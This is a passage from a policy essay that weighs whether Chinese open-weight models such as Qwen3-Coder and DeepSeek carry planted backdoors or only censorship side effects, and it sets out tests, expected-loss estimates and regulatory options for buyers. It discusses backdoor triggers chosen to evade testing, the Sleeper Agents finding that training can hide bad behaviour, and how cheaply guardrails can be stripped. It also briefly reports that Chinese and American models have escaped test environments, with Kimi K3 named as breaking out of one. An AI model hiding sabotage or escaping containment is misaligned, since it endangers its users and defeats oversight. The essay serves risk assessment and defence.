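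A leak is also less likely to expose hidden sabotage in China than in the United States, though this is far from impossible. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that many Chinese labs withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policies. Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai used to publish a list of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, but it removed the list and now says it will publish such findings through state databases. US law doesn't guarantee public disclosure either, but OpenAI and Anthropic have recently disclosed several incidents voluntarily.

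The lack of a discovery therefore counts against sabotage without coming close to ruling it out. Remler counts seven leading Chinese developers. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of having planted a backdoor, the chance that at least one had done so would be about 30 percent. The chance that the public would have heard of none would be about 72 percent if searches found 90 percent of backdoors, and about 90 percent if they found only 30 percent.

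### Replies from Beijing and the developers

There is no known public reply from the Chinese government or the developers to the argument that censorship is evidence of sabotage, although the government has answered other accusations. CNA's *Chinese AI models at the centre of growing divide in Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that, after the US Treasury secretary questioned whether Chinese developers were using stolen material, China's Commerce Ministry rejected the American accusations as having no basis in fact or law. That dispute was about copying American models. The Associated Press reported that China also defended DeepSeek after the October ban.

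The developers have mostly stayed silent. DeepSeek did not respond to Semafor about CTGT's censorship research, and none of the four Chinese companies answered Fox News about Booz Allen's results. Their silence is almost no evidence either way, because an innocent company might also see little to gain from answering a hostile American news story. A denial would be little better, since a guilty company could issue one just as easily. Alibaba could provide more useful evidence by letting outside researchers examine the coding examples and scoring rules it used to train Qwen3-Coder, since this would be much riskier if that material contained instructions to sabotage American clients.

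## What the difference changes for those choosing a model

A security team that finds an open administrator's page in its app has to close it, whoever left it open. Kaplan and Luria both make similar arguments, and in their view buyers can leave the question of intent to diplomats.

The argument is almost entirely right for code that a model has already written. Attackers can exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a planted one, and the firm has to find and patch it either way. The only difference is that a firm that suspects sabotage should check sooner for signs of a break-in, because a saboteur already knows where the flaw is.

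But someone choosing a model has to predict how it will behave on work it hasn't done yet, and the cause affects that prediction.

### What the cause predicts

Suppose a company has a model handle 3,000 typical support tickets and never sees it send data to the wrong place. By a common rule of thumb, the company can be 95 percent confident that the true rate on similar tickets is below 3 divided by 3,000, or 0.1 percent. That limit is useful if the company is worried about a side effect, because next month's tickets will resemble the ones in the test. But a saboteur would choose a trigger that tests leave out, such as a date next year, and 3,000 clean results are almost no evidence against such a trigger. Accidental triggers can also be odd, like the fishing trip in the recipe experiment, but nobody chose them to evade tests, so a cue that is rare in a realistic test should also be rare in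 use.

A fix is easier to trust when the weakness is a side effect of training. If Qwen3-Coder writes weaker code for American clients because it saw too few good examples, more examples should help, and the firm can measure the improvement. If someone planted the weakness, fixing it is less reassuring because the same person may have planted a second trigger. In *Sleeper Agents*, training against the bad behavior sometimes hid it better. Removing the firm's name from prompts and license notices before the model reads them is an easy precaution that could work in either case. It fails if the model can infer the client from other clues or if the trigger is something else.

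Companies that use open-weight models often have nobody to ask for a repair. Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The company that hosts a model may not help either. According to Microsoft's documentation, cited in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, the company has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, which include the open-weight Chinese ones, and leaves risk and safety evaluation to the customer.

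A firm that thinks a flaw is accidental can report it to the developer, who has a commercial reason to fix it. But if the firm suspects sabotage, reporting the flaw would reveal to the saboteur which trigger it had found. The firm could instead retrain its own copy or replace the model, but DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

The next release may also be worse. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* found DeepSeek's R1-0528 more rigid on political questions than earlier versions, which had at least tried to give answers of some depth. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says CAISI has found ideological alignment deepening with every new Chinese model. That seems too strong, because Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same in Chinese as the older R1-0528. Still, if political training does weaken code by accident, a developer that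 adds more such training could make its model's code worse without noticing.

A downloaded model doesn't change until its owner replaces it, so a buyer can keep using the version it tested. A buyer who does so misses later improvements, including better resistance to attack. A clean record for one version does little to rule out sabotage in the next, because every release gives a saboteur a new opportunity.

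### A response for each diagnosis

| Diagnosis | What the buyer can do | Main weakness of the response |
|---|---|---|
| Overt censorship | Measure it in the product's own languages and subjects, then tell users about it or send those subjects to another model | Omissions are harder to catch than refusals |
| Training side effect | Test the model on the firm's own tasks, with and without clients' names, and review what it writes | Accidental triggers can depend on unexpected cues |
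| Suspected planted backdoor | Limit what the model can reach, and reject it if the possible damage is still too great | Ordinary tests can't clear the model, and strict limits may make it useless |

Few buyers will know for certain which problem a model has, and one model could have all three. The responses don't conflict, though, and limits on access also reduce the harm from accidents and outside attackers. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face says in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall) that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions an agent receives and the sandbox it runs in. A buyer controls both even when the training data are secret.

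For any proposed use, the buyer can ask what the model will have access to, which failure is most likely, what a test could reveal, and how bad the worst outcome would be.

### A news-summary tool

A publisher might want a Chinese model to summarize foreign news in English and Chinese. The model would receive an article and return a paragraph. It couldn't open files, send messages or run commands, so a backdoor could do little more than distort a summary.

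Censorship is a more likely problem than sabotage. Naseh and colleagues saw none when R1 summarized censored articles, but the publisher may be using a different model. Its editors could have the model summarize 200 articles about Chinese politics and 200 about politics elsewhere, in both languages, and mark every important fact the summaries omit. They should also run the same articles through an American model, because Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State media control influences large language models* that state media can slant American models too.

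If the Chinese model drops noticeably more, the publisher can send stories about China to another model and keep the cheap one for football. But it is hard to decide which stories are about China. Speaking to Semafor, CTGT's Cyril Gorlla asked how such a model would describe risk in the Chinese property sector. An editor might file that story under business and not think to test it for political slant.

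Censorship matters much less to a company that summarizes its own records. Airbnb uses a customized Qwen model to summarize about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. Few of these will involve a subject that Beijing restricts, but Airbnb should still test the model on a few complaints about apartments in Taiwan.

### A coding assistant at an ordinary firm

A hypothetical firm that makes appointment software for dentists would save $60,000 a year by using a Chinese coding model instead of an American one. The model could read and write the firm's code but not release it, so a flaw could hurt someone only if a reviewer missed it.

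The firm can compare the saving with the extra loss it should expect from breaches:

expected extra loss = N × d × (1 − c) × e × L + p × q × M.

The part before the plus sign covers ordinary flaws, and the part after it covers a planted backdoor. All the values are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Pieces of software the model writes in a year | 200 |
| d | Extra share with a serious flaw, compared with the American model | 10 percentage points |
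| c | Share of those flaws that review catches | 80% |
| e | Chance that attackers exploit a remaining flaw | 1% |
| L | Cost of an ordinary breach | $500,000 |
| p | Chance that the model has a backdoor | 5% |
| q | Chance that someone uses it against this firm in a year, if it exists | 0.1% |
| M | Cost of a breach through the backdoor | $5 million |

The model would write 20 extra flawed pieces of software, and four would survive review, adding $20,000 at an expected cost of $5,000 each. The backdoor adds only $250, even assuming that review never catches it. The firm would save almost $40,000 overall by choosing the Chinese model.

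Whether the firm saves money by switching depends mainly on how many ordinary flaws its review catches. With no review, those flaws would cost $100,000, and the firm would lose about $40,000 by switching. It would break even if review caught about 40 percent of them. The chance of a backdoor, p, hardly matters by comparison. Even if the firm were certain that the model had one, the backdoor would cost it only $5,000 a year, because spies are unlikely to target dentists' appointments. If p stayed at 5 percent, the chance of an attack on this firm would have to reach 16 percent a year to cancel the saving.

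The firm can improve its estimate of d by having both models write about 300 pieces of its own software, then attacking the code. It shouldn't use the 10-point figure from Hirundo's study as its estimate, because that study compared two clients of one model. Some Chinese models may add no flaws, as Kimi K2.5's score in Booz Allen's test suggests.

The calculation depends on who the firm's customers are. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out that code written for a startup may later end up with a defense contractor. A firm that starts selling to the military should therefore re-examine the value of q and the code it has already shipped.

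### An agent on a defense network

The third buyer wants an agent to maintain computers on a defense network, so the agent needs credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it log in and change settings. Booz Allen reports that the Pentagon has banned Chinese models on government systems for employees and contractors, which largely settles the decision in the United States. An allied government without such a ban would still have to decide whether to use a Chinese model.

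Here a single action could do the damage before anyone reviews it, and a foreign intelligence service would have a strong motive to use a backdoor if it had one. Suppose the worst outcome would cost $1 billion and a backdoor, if one existed, had a 20 percent chance of being used in a given year. With a 5 percent chance that a backdoor exists, the expected loss is $10 million a year. The same $60,000 saving would justify the risk only if the government put the chance of a backdoor below 0.03 percent.

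No available test could support that much confidence. Even if a search that catches 90 percent of backdoors found none, the estimate would still be about 0.5 percent, roughly 17 times too high. The government's decision depends on this probability, which it can't measure and which hardly affected the dentists' supplier. The government should reject the model unless it can limit the damage.

The agent could be limited to diagnosing faults while people make the repairs, or it could be given keys that expire within minutes and open one machine at a time. If such limits cut the worst outcome to $1 million, the expected loss would fall to $10,000, but an agent with so little freedom might not be worth having.

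An American model would need many of the same limits. CAISI's tests showed that attackers can hijack agents of any origin. Chinese and American models have both escaped from test environments. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 broke out of one belonging to the UK's AI Security Institute.

An ally that uses hosted American models also risks losing access to them, a risk that downloaded Chinese models don't carry. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The order required a license before any foreign person could use them, and most of the world lost access for about three weeks. A defense ministry that couldn't tolerate such an outage would need an open-weight model from a country it trusts.

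### Bans, open use and labels

Policymakers make the same choice for many buyers at once. Booz Allen wants the United States to block Chinese and other untrusted models from government and critical infrastructure by default, and says models that "cannot be proven trustworthy and reliable" should stay out. It would let private companies use foreign models for sensitive coding if the models had passed independent tests and were under contractual control and continuous monitoring.

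Booz Allen adds that such a ban would be reciprocal, because China keeps American models out of its government. Reciprocity may be a fair principle for trade, but it is irrelevant to whether Qwen is safe.

If Olejnik is right that Booz Allen published too little evidence, the tests don't support a ban. Others argue more fully for keeping the models available. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing every sufficiently capable model for cybersecurity, biological weapons and escape from human control. A model that passed could enter the American market regardless of its origin, and regulators could withdraw it if later tests found a flaw. Lawfare also opposes an outright ban, because Chinese open-weight models are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and have helped defend against attacks.

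Fedasiuk shares the concern about backdoors but thinks a ban would fail. Anyone can download DeepSeek and Qwen from dozens of sites, and a broad ban would also cover thousands of adapted models whose makers have no connection to Chinese security services. He suggests that the Federal Trade Commission require AI services to disclose where they process and store users' data. He also thinks customers should be able to learn where a product's base model was trained. He would prohibit federal contractors from using models that process data on servers within reach of a foreign adversary.

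Labels work only if they are accurate and people act on them. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) describes Cisco research showing that a country-of-origin label can obscure which models a product was built from and what behavior it inherited. Smalley reports that the House committees recommend an AI bill of materials, which could help if it listed every ancestor of a model. Fedasiuk himself expects most individuals and cost-conscious startups to keep using Chinese models regardless of the label.

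A label can also discourage use rather than inform it. In November 2026, the Trump administration was considering whether to make companies such as Airbnb announce on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes the idea as part of a "name and shame" campaign. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that such labels would be meaningless without public evaluations to give them context. That is right about safety, since a customer can't learn from "contains Qwen" whether the product's code is secure, but the customer would at least know what to test.

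### Who has to prove what

The main disagreement is over the burden of proof. Booz Allen wants to exclude a model until someone shows that it is trustworthy. Nobody can fully prove that about a model with secret training data, and Fedasiuk writes that no certification can guarantee the absence of a backdoor. A rule that requires such proof is therefore a permanent ban. If regulators applied the rule evenly, it would also exclude American models whose developers keep their training data private.

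Booz Allen avoids that result by treating Chinese origin as a reason for distrust. There is a precedent for this. In 2024, the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software, regardless of how well it worked, because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. This is a reasonable premise for a defense network. But it justifies distrusting Qwen3-Coder even without the finding that the model's vulnerability score rose by 130 percent, and that finding, which comes from one experiment with no proof of intent, won't persuade anyone who rejects the premise.

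China could also apply this premise to American AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* that Beijing called Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, a security backdoor. By Booz Allen's standard, China could ban Claude Code without proving that claim.

Opponents of a ban expect its supporters to show harm. This standard protects buyers from losing useful tools because of a rumor, but a well-made backdoor may leave no evidence until someone uses it. A defense ministry that waited for proof might not get it until an attack. Market-wide testing has the same weakness, since a model with a backdoor could pass and keep its certificate until the trigger appeared.

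Fedasiuk's labels leave most of the judgment to buyers, who know best how much a failure would harm them but often can't test a model themselves. A large bank could hire a team to attack the code, but a dentist buying appointment software could only read the label.

The burden of proof should depend on the possible damage. The supplier should have to show why the risk is acceptable if a model will run an agent with credentials on a defense network, but whoever wants to forbid a model for summarizing news should have to show harm. Hussein Abbass, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, has similarly suggested that each country classify models for appropriate uses, as it does movies (Drecksler, 2026, *No security backdoor has been publicly documented*).

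The hard cases are in between, such as a chatbot that answers billing questions for a power company. Booz Allen's default block would cover it, because a power company is critical infrastructure. The House committees would remove Chinese models only from sensitive functions within such companies, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The committees' proposal fits the danger better if the chatbot cannot reach the systems that run the grid.

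### Two expensive mistakes

A company that treats censorship as proof of sabotage will pay to remove models that may have been safe for its purpose. It may also give up a useful defense. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to analyze its July break-in, and would have lost that help if it had refused to use one. Worse, the company may start to trust any model that answers the Tiananmen question, including a renamed Qwen that someone has retrained to answer it.

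Companies that drop Chinese models aren't always making this mistake. They can reasonably fear a future ban, or the loss of government customers, without believing that the models contain a backdoor. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk".

Removing a model's censorship doesn't prove that the model is safe. Fedasiuk told Rest of World that developers can train the censorship out after release and label products built on Chinese models, and that this handles the risk without a ban. Those steps may handle the censorship, but a backdoor that responds to a date or a client's name needn't be connected to the answers about Tiananmen, and further training doesn't reliably remove one. Experiments with decensored models haven't yet settled whether the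 political training and the weak code share a cause.

Decensoring can also introduce new problems. Semafor notes that if people can easily strip out censorship, they can do the same to other guardrails. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee put the cost of removing the safeguards from Z.ai's latest open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of computing. A careless edit meant to restore answers about Taiwan might also make a model more willing to write malware. Whoever does the editing is also one more party that could secretly sabotage the model. A firm that buys a decensored Qwen should therefore treat it as a new model, repeat its code tests, and keep the same limits on what the model can access.
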